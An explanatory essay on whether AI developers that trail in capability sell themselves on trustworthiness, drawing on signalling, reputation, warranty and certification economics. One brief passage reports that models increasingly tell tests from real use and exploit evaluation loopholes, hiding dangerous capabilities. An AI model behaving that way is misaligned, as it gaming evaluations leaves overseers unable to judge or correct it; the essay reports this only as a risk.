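# Selling trustworthiness from behind: safety and ethics as a competitive strategy in AI

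## What does it mean to compete on trustworthiness from behind?

States and companies whose AI systems lag behind the best available often sell them as safer, more ethical or more reliable than a rival's. The best-known case is the European Union, which has presented itself as the home of trustworthy AI since the late 2010s. Yet Mistral, the French company behind Europe's best-known models, came last of nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which an expert panel grades companies on their safety practices.

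Europe may still be sincere despite the mismatch, because the European Union writes rules while Mistral builds models, and the two need not want the same thing. But the mismatch raises the question of whether being behind leads actors to talk about trust, and whether that talk makes anything safer.

A trailing actor is a state or company whose best AI systems are clearly less capable than the best available. The leader is the state or company with the most capable systems. The capability gap is the distance between them, measured in benchmark results or in months. Trust branding means presenting one's AI as safer, more ethical or more reliable than rivals' to win buyers, investment or influence.

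### Who leads and who trails

At the end of 2026, American companies lead in AI. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one Intelligence Index. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the fifth version of the index in October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first at 58 points. Three weeks later, newer models from the same two companies led the index, with Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second at about 62 points (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

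China comes next. Its best entry in October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. The research group Epoch AI put the average Chinese lag from 2023 to the end of 2025 at seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Other measures make the gap look small. Stanford University's annual AI Index found a difference of only 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

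Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. Evaluations with private questions or held-out answers carry 60 per cent of the weight in the new Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis found that the best open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the trained model for others to run, or in Kimi's case has promised to) was 3 points behind the leader on the old version and 12 points behind on the new one. Developers can tune a model to public tests, on purpose or not, so the private ones are probably the better guide. But the mix of tasks also changed, which may account for some of the wider gap. A model that trails overall can still lead on a particular test. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, had the highest score of any model on one of the nine evaluations, a test of command-line work.

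Europe is much further back. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reported that Mistral's flagship was the top-ranked model from outside the United States and China. It scores 25 on the new index, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026). That is less than half the leaders' score and 11 points below Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model. If Mistral has the best model from outside those two countries, Canada's developers trail by at least as much.

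The gap in funding is wider than the gap in scores. Stanford put private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1, according to The Next Web. The same Stanford report counted 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones, according to a Caixin Global digest (2026). Mistral, a European start-up, raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation above €21 billion, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026), a Taiwanese news story. That is a large sum for a European start-up, but roughly 1 per cent of the American total.

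Computing power is harder to compare because developers seldom publish how much they use. Epoch AI's rough estimates for some 2025 models put training at 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for OpenAI's GPT-5, 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 and 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The two American runs were therefore about 4 and 33 times as large as Alibaba's. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, according to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026).

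"Trailing" covers very different positions. A Chinese laboratory a few months behind may reasonably hope to catch up, while a European or Canadian laboratory has more reason to look for another way to compete.

### Two claims that can fail separately

The idea that actors who are behind in AI compete on trustworthiness contains two claims. The motive claim is that they brand themselves as trustworthy because they are behind. The investment claim is that this choice changes their safety investment, meaning the money, staff or computing power they actually use, or the delay they actually accept, to reduce the harm an AI system may do.

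The motive claim and the investment claim can each be true without the other. Suppose a government brands its AI as trustworthy because its voters distrust large technology firms, and would have done so even if it were ahead. The motive claim is false of that government, but the branding may still oblige its agencies to pay for testing they would otherwise have skipped. If a company turns to trust purely because it cannot win on benchmarks, and spends the money on advertising, the motive claim is true but safety investment hasn't changed. The investment claim also doesn't specify whether spending rises or falls. A firm that has built its reputation on safety may spend more to protect it, or may find that the reputation attracts enough customers without the spending.

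Four things are easily confused in this discussion: what an actor claims, what it spends on safety, how safe its systems are, and what buyers believe. Evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. A company can spend heavily on safety and still release a dangerous system, while a system with no safety spending behind it may do little harm because it isn't very capable. Buyers' beliefs may be unrelated to the company's claims, its spending, or the actual safety of its systems.

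### What the word "trustworthy" covers

Trust is an appealing selling point partly because the word covers several promises, which differ in who loses when the seller breaks them.

| Component | What the seller promises | Who mainly loses if the promise fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Correct answers, and an admission when the system does not know | The buyer, and people who rely on the buyer's work |
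| Privacy | Confidential treatment of data | The buyer, and the people whom the data describe |
| Fairness | No unjustified worse treatment of some groups | The applicants, patients or tenants whom the buyer assesses |
| Sovereign control | Computing power, data or models under the control of the country that uses them | The buyer and its government |
| Prevention of misuse | No help for fraudsters, hackers or weapon-makers | Victims who never dealt with the seller |
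| Prevention of catastrophe | No loss of human control and no harm on a mass scale | Potentially everyone, in every country |

Experts draw the boundaries differently. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. Malfunctions include both everyday unreliability and the loss of human control over AI. The 2026 edition is limited to risks at the frontier of capability, so it leaves out bias and privacy, which the previous edition covered. A company could do well on everything in the report and badly on fairness, or the reverse, and call itself trustworthy either way.

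Trustworthiness covers several different qualities, which helps explain the contrast between Europe's reputation and Mistral's grade. Mistral advertises Large 4 as "Trusted by Defenders", meaning people who defend computer networks, and stresses that the model was trained in Europe and that customers can run it on their own machines. In *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, Nolan (2026) describes a pitch to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI. Mistral offers them control and continuity. The Future of Life Institute's panel graded Mistral on other matters, including risk assessment and preparation for extreme dangers. A bank could therefore be right to trust Mistral with its records even if the panel was right to fail the company on safety.

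The components can even conflict. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, gives its customers more control than any contract could, because nobody can switch the model off from abroad. But the developer also gives up the power to cut off a customer who turns out to be a criminal.

### Harm to people outside the sale

A market rewards reliability and sovereign control much more readily than the prevention of misuse and catastrophe, because the first two mostly benefit the buyer, while prevention mostly benefits third parties, people who are neither buyer nor seller. Economists call harm to third parties an externality.

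Suppose a safety measure costs the seller *c* per customer, is worth *b* to the customer and is worth *e* to everybody else. The customer will pay at most *b* extra for it, so a profit-seeking seller adopts it only if *b* is greater than *c*. Society gains whenever *b* + *e* is greater than *c*. The market therefore fails to supply worthwhile measures when *b* is less than *c* but *b* + *e* is greater. In an invented example, a filter against requests for help with fraud might cost €5 per customer, be worth €1 to the customer and save strangers €20, but no seller would install it for profit. For some safeguards *b* may even be negative, because a filter that stops criminals will sometimes refuse honest users too.

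Better information does not solve this problem, because the customer in the example may know exactly how good the filter is and still decline to pay €5 for a benefit worth €1. Making *e* matter to the buyer or seller can solve it. Liability law does this when it makes one of them pay for the damage. Some customers also give weight to *e* because they care about strangers or want to be seen to care. A government that buys AI for its hospitals and ministries has reason to count harm to its own citizens as part of *b*, but much less reason to count harm to foreigners. Trust branding aimed at governments might therefore do more for fairness and privacy at home than for preventing a catastrophe that would cross borders.

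### What a buyer can and cannot check

A separate obstacle concerns what buyers can find out. Economists sort a product's attributes by when, if ever, buyers can judge them. Philip Nelson drew the distinction between the first two kinds in 1970.

A search attribute is one that buyers can judge before they pay. An AI model's price is a search attribute, and so is the right to run the model on one's own servers, which a lawyer can confirm by reading the licence.

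Buyers can judge an experience attribute only by using the product. A law firm, for example, learns how often a model invents court cases by giving it real work for a few months and checking the results.

A credence attribute is one that the buyer cannot judge even after using the product. Whether a model would help a stranger design a weapon is an example, because a law firm could use the model happily for years and never find out. Even specialists struggle to judge this. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. The seller may therefore not know the quality of its own product either, which is worse than the textbook case, where a mechanic knows whether the car needed a new gearbox.

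The categories overlap, and outside testing can move an attribute from one to the next. Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer a factual question correctly. Anyone can look up the figure before buying, and for GPT-6.2 Astra, the second most capable model on the firm's index, it is 59 per cent. So a leader in general capability can be weak on a kind of reliability that customers care about, and a trailing actor could honestly compete on it if its own model guesses less.

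Harm to outsiders and poor information are different failures, but they tend to affect the same components of trustworthiness. Customers cannot see whether a seller is preventing a catastrophe, and they get little of the benefit if it is. Privacy is an exception because a leak hurts the buyer, who often cannot tell whether the seller keeps the data. A trustworthy inspector could therefore solve most of the privacy problem, but an inspector alone could not do the same for misuse, because misuse also harms outsiders.

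If trailing actors respond to what buyers will pay for, they are likely to spend the most on reliability and sovereign control, less on preventing misuse, and the least on preventing catastrophe. A rise in total spending on "trust" could completely hide this pattern.

### What would count as evidence

Timing is the most useful evidence for the claim that actors sell trustworthiness because they are behind. The claim gains a good deal of support if an actor takes up trust branding after falling behind and drops it after catching up, but loses support if the branding came before the gap or if leaders do just as much of it. Anthropic doesn't fit the claim well, since it holds first place on the capability index and also came first in the safety ranking that put Mistral last. Trailing actors who compete on price or openness and hardly mention safety would also count against the claim, at least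 as a general rule. China's laboratories are a natural comparison because they trail but aren't European or Canadian.

Official explanations deserve some suspicion, since any government would rather announce that it values ethics than that it has lost a race. A strategy paper that emphasizes values is therefore weak evidence of motive. A paper in which officials admit that they cannot match American spending and propose trust as the alternative is better evidence, because the admission is unflattering.

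Testing the investment claim requires figures from before and after the branding on safety budgets, staff numbers, computing power set aside for testing, and releases that a company held back. Ideally, one would compare them with those of a similar actor that never sold itself on trust. Published policies are weaker evidence, since a company can write one in a week. Law also complicates the comparison, because if a statute requires every firm in a market to test its models, higher spending there may have nothing to do with any firm's branding, although the statute may itself be part of a state's own branding.

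Safety effort can be measured as a share of a company's budget or as a total amount. A trailing company with a hundredth of a leader's money could spend twice the share of its budget on safety and still do a fiftieth of the work. The share better indicates whether trust branding has changed a company's priorities. For people at risk from the system, the amount of testing and protection actually done matters more, and so does the amount the system needs.

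## When should a buyer believe a claim of trustworthiness?

A hospital that buys an AI system can rarely see how much each developer spends on safety, and would struggle to judge the results if it could. It sees prices, published documents and claims, but every developer has a reason to claim it is trustworthy, whether or not it is. Economists have studied this problem since 1970, mostly through the examples of used cars and job applicants. Roughly, they advise buyers to ask what a lying seller would have to spend or give up to make the same claim.

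### How bad products drive out good ones

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, examined markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Buyers who can't tell a good used car from a bad one (a "lemon") will pay the same price for both, based on the average quality. That price is less than a good car is worth, so some owners of good cars don't sell. The average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and more of the better cars leave the market.

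In Akerlof's numerical example, the market vanishes. The quality *x* of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every sale could benefit both. But at a price *p*, only owners who value their cars below *p* will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. Buyers value a car of that quality at 0.75*p*, which is less than the price. The average car is worth less to buyers than its price at any other price too, so nobody trades.

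AI developers can also choose how safe to make their systems. Suppose buyers would pay 100 for a system they knew to be trustworthy and 60 for any other, and half of all systems are trustworthy. Buyers who cannot tell the difference will pay the average, 80. If trustworthiness costs a developer 30, any one developer can skip the work, still charge 80 and keep the 30. Once enough developers do this, buyers notice and the price falls towards 60. Akerlof included in the cost of dishonesty both the money that cheated buyers lose and the honest business that never takes place.

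The argument assumes that sellers know more than buyers. AI developers may not know much more, since they cannot fully test their own systems. Akerlof found that when buyers and sellers share the same estimate of each car's quality, cars still sell at prices that reflect it. So shared ignorance needn't destroy a market for AI, but even an honest developer can't disclose dangers it hasn't found.

Akerlof also noticed that when buyers judge a whole group by its average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to the group, while the seller who provides it bears the cost. This applies to the label "European AI". If twenty equally large firms share the label and buyers don't distinguish between them, a firm that improves its safety gets about a twentieth of the benefit to the label's reputation. A government that promotes a national reputation for trustworthy AI may therefore weaken each firm's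 incentive to be trustworthy, unless buyers have another way to identify the trustworthy firms.

### What makes a signal informative

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes one way for good sellers to identify themselves. Employers cannot see how productive a job applicant will be, but they can see the applicant's education. In Spence's example, productive workers are worth 2 to an employer and other workers are worth 1. Workers can get a qualification that does not make them more productive. Getting it takes money, time and effort worth *k* to other workers but only *k*/2 to productive workers. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with the qualification and 1 to anyone without it. Productive workers will get it if 2 − *k*/2 is more than 1, and the others won't if 2 − *k* is less than 1. Any *k* between 1 and 2 meets both conditions, so employers can identify the productive workers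 by their qualification.

Earning a qualification is a signal, an observable action from which others infer a quality they cannot see. It informs employers because it costs more for people who lack the quality. Even a very expensive action is useless as a signal if everyone faces the same cost and gets the same reward.

An outside audit could work like this for AI. Suppose again that buyers pay 100 for a system they believe to be trustworthy and 60 for any other, and ignore all costs except the audit. A trustworthy firm pays 20 for the audit because its tests and records are already in order. An untrustworthy firm pays 50 because it also has to hide its problems or fix them in a hurry.

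| Cost of the audit or badge | Trustworthy firm's net price with it | Untrustworthy firm's net price with it | Either firm's price without it | Who wants it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 50 | 80 | 50 | 60 | Only the trustworthy firm |
| 20 and 30 | 80 | 70 | 60 | Both |
| 5 and 5 | 95 | 95 | 60 | Both |

At costs of 20 and 50, only the trustworthy firm buys the audit. Economists call this a separating outcome, because good and bad sellers act differently, so buyers can tell them apart. The gap between the two prices is 40, so separation requires an audit that costs the trustworthy firm less than 40 and the untrustworthy firm more than 40.

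Now suppose that consultants learn to get an untrustworthy firm through the audit for 30. The firm would net 70 with the audit and only 60 without it, so some untrustworthy firms get audited. Buyers then trust audits less, and the price of an audited system falls. If the market has equal numbers of trustworthy and untrustworthy firms, the price settles at 90, when a third of the untrustworthy firms have been audited and one audited system in four is untrustworthy. The remaining untrustworthy firms have no reason to get audited, because they would net 60 either way.

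A badge that costs every firm 5 gives buyers no information. Every firm buys it, buyers pay the average of 80, and each firm nets 75, which is 5 less than if the badge didn't exist. This is a pooling outcome, in which good and bad sellers act alike. No firm gains by dropping the badge alone, because buyers would assume the firm was untrustworthy and pay only 60. Spence found the same result in the job market, where everyone may have to hold a qualification that conveys no information.

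Even an informative signal can leave honest firms worse off. With the audit, a trustworthy firm nets 80. If seven firms in ten are trustworthy and no audit exists, buyers pay an average of 88. Honest firms would prefer to have no audit, but once it exists they have to buy it. Similarly, the productive workers among Spence's job applicants could gain from the signal only if they were few enough, relative to the difference between its cost to them and its cost to less productive workers.

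An informative audit also doesn't necessarily make anything safer. It raises safety if the cheapest way for a bad firm to pass is to do the missing safety work, but not if coaching the staff and tidying the documents is cheaper. Spence added that an action may signal one ability and not another. For example, an audit of data handling might reveal a lot about privacy but nothing about whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

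### When reputation keeps a seller honest

Spence assumed that job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation. AI companies sell to the same customers for years, so they have future business to lose.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the threat of losing future sales is enough to keep a seller honest. They assumed that every buyer hears of any cheating and never returns. Even then, the seller will cheat if competition has pushed the price down to cost, because it has no future profit to lose. To prevent cheating, buyers have to pay a premium above cost, which Klein and Leffler compared to "protection money".

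The size of the premium follows from a short calculation. Let *m* be the premium per period, *s* the saving per period from secretly cutting quality and *r* the interest rate. Let *q* be the chance per period that buyers discover the cut, after which the seller loses the premium for good. Cutting quality for one period brings in *s*. With probability *q*, it also costs the seller *m* in every later period, a loss worth *m*/*r* today. Honesty pays if *s* is no greater than *qm*/*r*, which gives

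*m* ≥ *rs*/*q*.

A seller who plans to keep cheating until caught faces the same condition. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derived an equivalent formula in which a competitive market sets the premium at exactly this minimum. He gave safety features as an example of qualities that buyers struggle to detect even after purchase.

With an interest rate of 10 per cent and a saving of 50, the premium depends heavily on the chance of discovery. The buyer also has to cover the 50 that quality costs, so the full price difference between the safe and unsafe products is the premium plus 50.

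| Chance of discovery per period (*q*) | Premium needed (*m*) | Price difference from the unsafe product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 60 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 150 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 550 |

For AI, *q* combines several chances. Suppose that neglected safety work leads to a serious incident one year in ten, and that investigators trace half of such incidents to the developer responsible. Then *q* is 0.05 and the necessary premium is 100. If most customers stay because the victims are strangers, and the developer loses only a fifth of its premium, the effect is the same as a *q* of 0.01. The necessary premium then rises to 500, which few customers would pay. Klein and Leffler pointed out that when the necessary premium exceeds the value of quality to buyers, nobody supplies it, even though some price would keep sellers honest.

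Slow discovery has a similar effect. In Shapiro's model, if buyers always discover quality but only after *n* periods, the premium is ((1 + *r*)ⁿ − 1)*s*. A ten-year delay raises the premium from 5 to about 80.

A clean record isn't strong evidence of trustworthiness when harm is rare. MacLeod (2006), in *Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts*, stressed that how well reputation works depends on the kind of good. Some goods usually perform well but occasionally fail even when the seller has been careful. Suppose a careful developer has a 1 per cent chance of a serious incident each year and a careless one has a 5 per cent chance. A buyer who initially thinks the developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and then sees ten years without an incident, should put the chance that it is careful at only about 60 per cent. Most AI companies haven't sold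 general-purpose systems for ten years.

Reputation is also a weak safeguard against the largest harms, because a seller can lose no more than its future profits, however much damage it does. A company that fears for its reputation has about as much reason to prevent an accident that would bankrupt it as one that would kill a million people.

Reputation is also a weaker safeguard when a seller doesn't expect to be around for long. Klein and Leffler showed that if buyers know which period will be a firm's last, no premium can keep it honest in that period. The same then holds for the period before, and so on back to the present. If the date is uncertain, a premium can still work, but it has to be higher. For a start-up with a one-in-five chance of failing each year whatever it does, the premium at *q* = 1 rises from 5 to about 19. Expected growth lowers the premium, since a growing company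 has more future business to protect. A trailing AI company may have both poor odds of survival and high hopes of growth, so being behind doesn't by itself determine how much its reputation is worth to it.

A developer that promises more safety than its rivals and also undercuts their prices may have little to lose by breaking the promise. It could still be honest, or just more efficient, but the buyer needs evidence beyond the promise itself.

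Regulation can lower the premium needed to sustain a reputation. The published version of Shapiro's paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), includes minimum quality standards, which limit how far a seller can cut quality. If a legal minimum reduces the possible saving from 50 to 20, the premium at *q* = 0.05 falls from 100 to 40. Buyers who wanted the cheaper, lower-quality product lose out. The standard also needs inspectors who can spot a breach, and they may find hidden harms as hard to detect as customers do.

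### Advertising and price as signals

Companies spend heavily on advertisements that contain almost no information. Philip Nelson, who separated search attributes from experience attributes, argued in 1974 that the spending itself can inform buyers. LibreTexts' *Advertising as Information* explains that what an advertisement can convey depends on the kind of attribute. Advertisements can state facts about search attributes, because customers can check them before buying. For experience attributes, which customers can judge only after buying, the argument relies on repeat purchases. Suppose winning a customer costs 30 in advertising, and each purchase brings a profit of 10. A good product earns 50 from a customer who buys five times, while a bad product earns 10 from a customer who buys once and leaves, so only the seller of the good product can afford to advertise.

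In Milgrom and Roberts's (1986) formal model, a seller can signal the quality of a new product through both its introductory price and its advertising. The result depends on repeat purchases, so it fails for credence attributes, which buyers cannot judge even after use. Customers who never notice that an AI system is unsafe keep buying it, so its developer can afford the same advertising campaign as the developer of a safe one.

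Klein and Leffler called Nelson's reasoning circular even for ordinary products, because buyers respond to advertising only if the best products advertise most, and the best products advertise most only if buyers respond. In their account, a company cannot get back the money it spends on an expensive campaign, so the spending makes sense only if the company expects a stream of premiums afterwards. The campaign therefore shows buyers that the company has something to lose. But a large stake deters cheating only if buyers are likely to discover the cheating, so advertising cannot make up for a very low *q*.

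High prices can also signal quality. According to *High and Declining Prices Signal Product Quality* (1991), a high price drives away some customers, which hurts a low-quality seller more because its lower costs mean it loses more profit on each lost sale. This works even if customers never come back, but only if the safer product costs more per customer, which often isn't the case in AI. Testing a model before release is a one-off expense. Afterwards, the careful and the careless developer may make the same profit on each sale, so a high price would lose them the same amount for each customer driven away.

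### Warranties and liability

A promise to pay for failures costs a seller more if its product fails more often. The buyers described earlier pay 100 for a trustworthy system and 60 for any other. If a failure does 1,000 of damage and a trustworthy firm's system has a 1 per cent chance of failing, promising to pay for the damage costs that firm 10 on average. The same promise would cost an untrustworthy firm, whose system has a 5 per cent chance of failing, an average of 50. A firm that buyers trust can charge 40 more, so only the trustworthy firm gains by making the promise. Buyers can therefore treat the promise as evidence of trustworthiness without an auditor inspecting either firm beforehand.

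The promise is worth no more than the firm can pay. If both firms would go bankrupt after paying 200, the expected costs drop to 2 and 10. Both firms now gain from making the promise, so buyers can't use it to tell them apart. Small companies face this problem sooner than large ones, so a trailing start-up may need an insurer to back its promise. An insurer that charges according to risk would restore the difference in cost, provided it can estimate the risk.

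Contracts and warranties are also weak when a breach is hard to prove. In MacLeod's account, a buyer will go to court only if the likely damages exceed the cost of the case. Klein and Leffler concluded that contracts and warranties work best where an outsider can cheaply specify and measure quality. An AI supplier could offer a warranty for the hours a service is available or for how accurately it processes invoices, but would have much more trouble writing one for subtle bias in medical advice. Time limits also leave gaps. Shapiro gave the example of a washing machine that its owner expects to last ten years but that is guaranteed for only one.

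MacLeod noted that when a contract sets a payment for failure, the seller harms its reputation by refusing to pay, not by the failure itself. This gives warranties an advantage over ordinary reputation, because other customers can see a refusal to pay more easily than they can judge whether the seller took enough care. But a warranty to the buyer doesn't cover harm to third parties, so either the law must give those victims a claim or the seller must voluntarily accept one.

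### Why honest companies don't always disclose

According to the "full disclosure principle", if sellers can prove their quality, only the bad ones will stay silent. Lecture notes from MIT present this as roughly the inverse of Akerlof's lemons principle. If five developers have systems worth 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60 and none discloses anything, buyers pay the average of 80, so the developers at 100 and 90 gain by publishing proof. The average among the silent developers then falls to 70, which gives the developer at 80 a reason to publish, and the developer at 70 follows for the same reason. Only the developer at 60 stays silent, and buyers can infer from its silence that its system is worth 60.

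This unravelling can stop early. If proof costs 12, the developer at 80 nets 68 by publishing, less than the 70 it gets by staying silent with the two developers below it. Unravelling also requires buyers to notice silence and draw the right conclusion, and many buyers of AI may not know which test results to ask for.

A more serious obstacle is that buyers may not know whether a silent developer has any results to hide. If buyers excuse developers who haven't run a test, developers may choose not to run it. Honest companies can also have good reasons for secrecy, such as to avoid showing attackers where a model is weak, but dishonest companies can give the same reasons. The argument also applies only to results that developers can prove. If a developer can publish false figures without penalty, its figures are no better than unsupported claims.

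### Why certifiers may reveal too little

Certification, in which an outside body states that a product or organisation meets a standard, could give buyers the proof they lack. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) considered it especially useful for "Potemkin attributes", which outsiders cannot identify without inside information. One of their examples is how thoroughly a developer tested its system.

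But certifiers have interests of their own. Alessandro Lizzeri showed in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) that a certifier with no competitors can do best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard. Suppose systems range evenly in value from 60 to 100, and buyers assume that any system without a certificate is worth 60. A certifier that passes everybody can charge each firm nearly 20, because a certificate raises the price from 60 to the average of 80. If it published exact scores, its most profitable fee would still be 20, but only the half of firms with systems worth more than 80 would pay, so it would earn an average of 10 per firm. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. A state that creates a single official label, as Canada might under its plans for AI certification, would need to set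 and publish strict criteria, because it couldn't rely on competition to produce them.

Competition is dangerous when firms choose their auditors and control the results, because an untrustworthy firm can keep hiring new auditors until one misses its problems. An auditor's right to publish then does more to separate trustworthy firms from untrustworthy ones than the audit itself. Suppose an audit costs 5 and finds serious problems at 80 per cent of untrustworthy firms and 10 per cent of trustworthy ones, and a good report adds 40 to the price. If firms can suppress bad reports, an untrustworthy firm needs five audits on average to get a good report. These cost 25, so it still profits. If auditors may publish whatever they find, and a bad report costs the firm 50, an untrustworthy firm faces an expected cost of 45 and stays away. The expected cost for a trustworthy firm is only 10.

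Cihon and colleagues identified two ways certification can fail. A firm may display a certificate without meeting its criteria, which they connected to ethics washing, where companies make ethical claims instead of changing their conduct. Or a firm may meet the criteria, but the criteria don't serve their purpose, as when they require a procedure that prevents very little harm. They recommended repeated assessments, independent assessors who collect their own evidence, and serious consequences for failure. They also warned that technical methods for checking fairness, safety and security were still under development, so even an honest AI certifier may be unable to measure what it certifies.

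### Which AI signals are hardest to fake

A buyer can apply the same test to the signals that AI companies and governments use, by asking how much harder each would be for a dishonest sender to produce than for an honest one. The list below ranks them from easiest to hardest to fake.

| Signal | How a dishonest company could fake it | What would make faking harder |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles | Write them | Almost nothing |
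| Published safety framework | Keep the commitments vague, or weaken them when they become inconvenient | Specific limits that outsiders can check |
| Disclosure report | Include what is flattering and leave out the rest | Standard questions and penalties for false answers |
| Delayed release | Describe an ordinary delay as a safety measure | Outside confirmation that the system was ready |
| Outside audit with a right to publish | Hide problems from the auditors | Broad access, and auditors who don't depend on the company for income |
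| Accepted liability | Promise more than it could ever pay | Insurance or assets that cover the promise |

A seller's stated ethical principles are cheap talk, meaning claims that are as easy to make when false as when true. Cheap talk can be useful when the seller has no reason to lie, for instance about which of two equally priced models is better at French. But every seller has a reason to say its models are safe, so that claim alone doesn't help a buyer tell which sellers are trustworthy.

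A safety framework, in which a developer describes the dangers it will test for and how it will respond, is also easy to publish. Its value comes later, if it is specific enough to check. Committing to a particular test before every release raises *q* because journalists and former employees can check whether the developer ran it, which they can't do with a statement like "We take safety seriously."

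Disclosure reports go a little further because they can make companies answer the same questions. Under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), an international initiative, companies can describe how they manage AI risks using a reporting framework developed by the OECD. Goldman (2026), in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, argues that such reporting helps companies compete. Goldman is the chief ethics officer of Salesforce, a business software company that was among the first to submit a report and helped with the framework's second version. Her article is good evidence that a company sees commercial value in disclosure. It does little to show that disclosure separates safe companies from unsafe ones, because companies write the reports themselves and a careless company can write a good one.

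Delayed releases are harder to rank as evidence of sincerity. Holding back a finished model can cost a company a lot of revenue, but it would cost a careless company about as much, and outsiders often cannot tell whether the model was finished. A trailing company that has missed its schedule can call the delay caution without giving up any extra revenue. If independent testers confirm that the model was ready and worth selling, a long delay belongs near the bottom of the table, among the signals that are hardest to fake.

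Liability ranks above audits because it automatically costs a company more if its product is more dangerous. That advantage holds only for harms that victims can prove and the company can pay for. For reliability and privacy, a buyer should give a lot of weight to a well-funded promise to pay. For the most extreme risks, an audit with broad access and a right to publish is better evidence than any promise of compensation, because no company could pay for a global catastrophe and there might be nobody left to sue.

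## Why would the trailing actor, and not the leader, sell trust?

A leader can buy the same audits and offer the same warranties as a trailing actor, and it usually has more money. If trailing actors are the ones who sell trust, doing so must be more worthwhile for them than for the leader. The usual explanation in economics is differentiation, which means offering a product that differs from rivals' in some attribute to avoid competing on price alone.

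### Why rivals avoid selling the same thing

*Stability in Competition* (Hotelling, 1929) starts from an old example in which two owners of mineral springs sell identical water that costs nothing to produce. If every buyer goes to the cheaper spring, either owner can take the whole market by slightly undercutting the other. The other owner then cuts further, and both end up earning nothing.

Hotelling thought real competition was gentler, because many customers stay with a seller despite a small difference in price. He imagined two shops on a street, where customers live evenly spread along it and pay to carry their purchases home. A shop that raises its price a little loses only a few of the customers who live between the two shops. Distance could stand for any difference between products, such as one cider being sweeter than another.

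Hotelling concluded that a new seller does best by differing only slightly from its rival. An exact copy of the rival's product risks a price war, but a new shop gains most by opening very close to the old one, on the side with more customers. He saw the same "excessive sameness" in shoes and political parties.

Fifty years later, d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979), in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*, found a mistake in this argument. When the shops are close together, each can gain by cutting its price enough to take all the other's customers, so no pair of profitable prices is stable. They changed the model so that the cost of carrying goods rises with the square of the distance, and found that each shop then gains by moving as far from the other as it can. On a street of length 1, with a carrying cost equal to the distance squared, shops a quarter of the way in from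 each end charge 0.5 and earn 0.25 each. At opposite ends they charge 1 and earn 0.5 each, and at the same spot they earn nothing.

Hotelling's street suits attributes on which tastes differ, such as sweetness, but almost every buyer would prefer a more capable AI system at the same price. Shaked and Sutton (1982), in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, studied products that all buyers rank in the same order but that richer buyers will pay more for. In their model, two firms each choose a quality and then a price, and production costs nothing. Equal quality would drive both prices to zero, so the firms choose different qualities and both make a profit.

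The weaker firm makes much less, though. If the richest buyer has three times the income of the poorest, and the products have qualities of 5 and 4, the model's formulas imply that the better firm sells to five-sixths of buyers at four times its rival's price, earning 20 times as much. The weaker firm gains when the better product improves, because the two products then compete less directly. If the better product's quality rises from 5 to 6, the weaker firm's revenue doubles.

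A trailing AI developer could therefore survive as the cheap option, but it would earn more if it were the best at something. None of these models is specific to trust, and the developer could also stand out by publishing its AI model's weights or by handling a local language well. Shaked and Sutton also left open which firm ends up with the better product, so their model can't explain why a particular company trails.

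### When trust can make up for weaker AI

Buyers may all like trustworthiness but disagree about how much it matters. A hospital might care about it a lot, and a student who wants help with an essay very little. A less capable firm could therefore win some buyers without charging less.

Suppose two AI systems cost the same, and each buyer values a system at its capability score plus *w* times its trust score. The weight *w* varies from buyer to buyer, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The leader scores 10 on capability and 4 on trust, while the trailing firm scores 7 and 8. A buyer therefore values the leader's system at 10 + 4*w* and the trailing firm's at 7 + 8*w*. The trailing firm's system is worth more to buyers whose *w* exceeds 0.75, so it wins a quarter of the market.

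| Change to the example | Leader's capability and trust | Trailing firm's capability and trust | Buyers the trailing firm wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 and 4 | 7 and 8 | 25% |
| The trailing firm becomes more capable | 10 and 4 | 8 and 8 | 50% |
| The trailing firm falls further behind | 10 and 4 | 4 and 8 | None |
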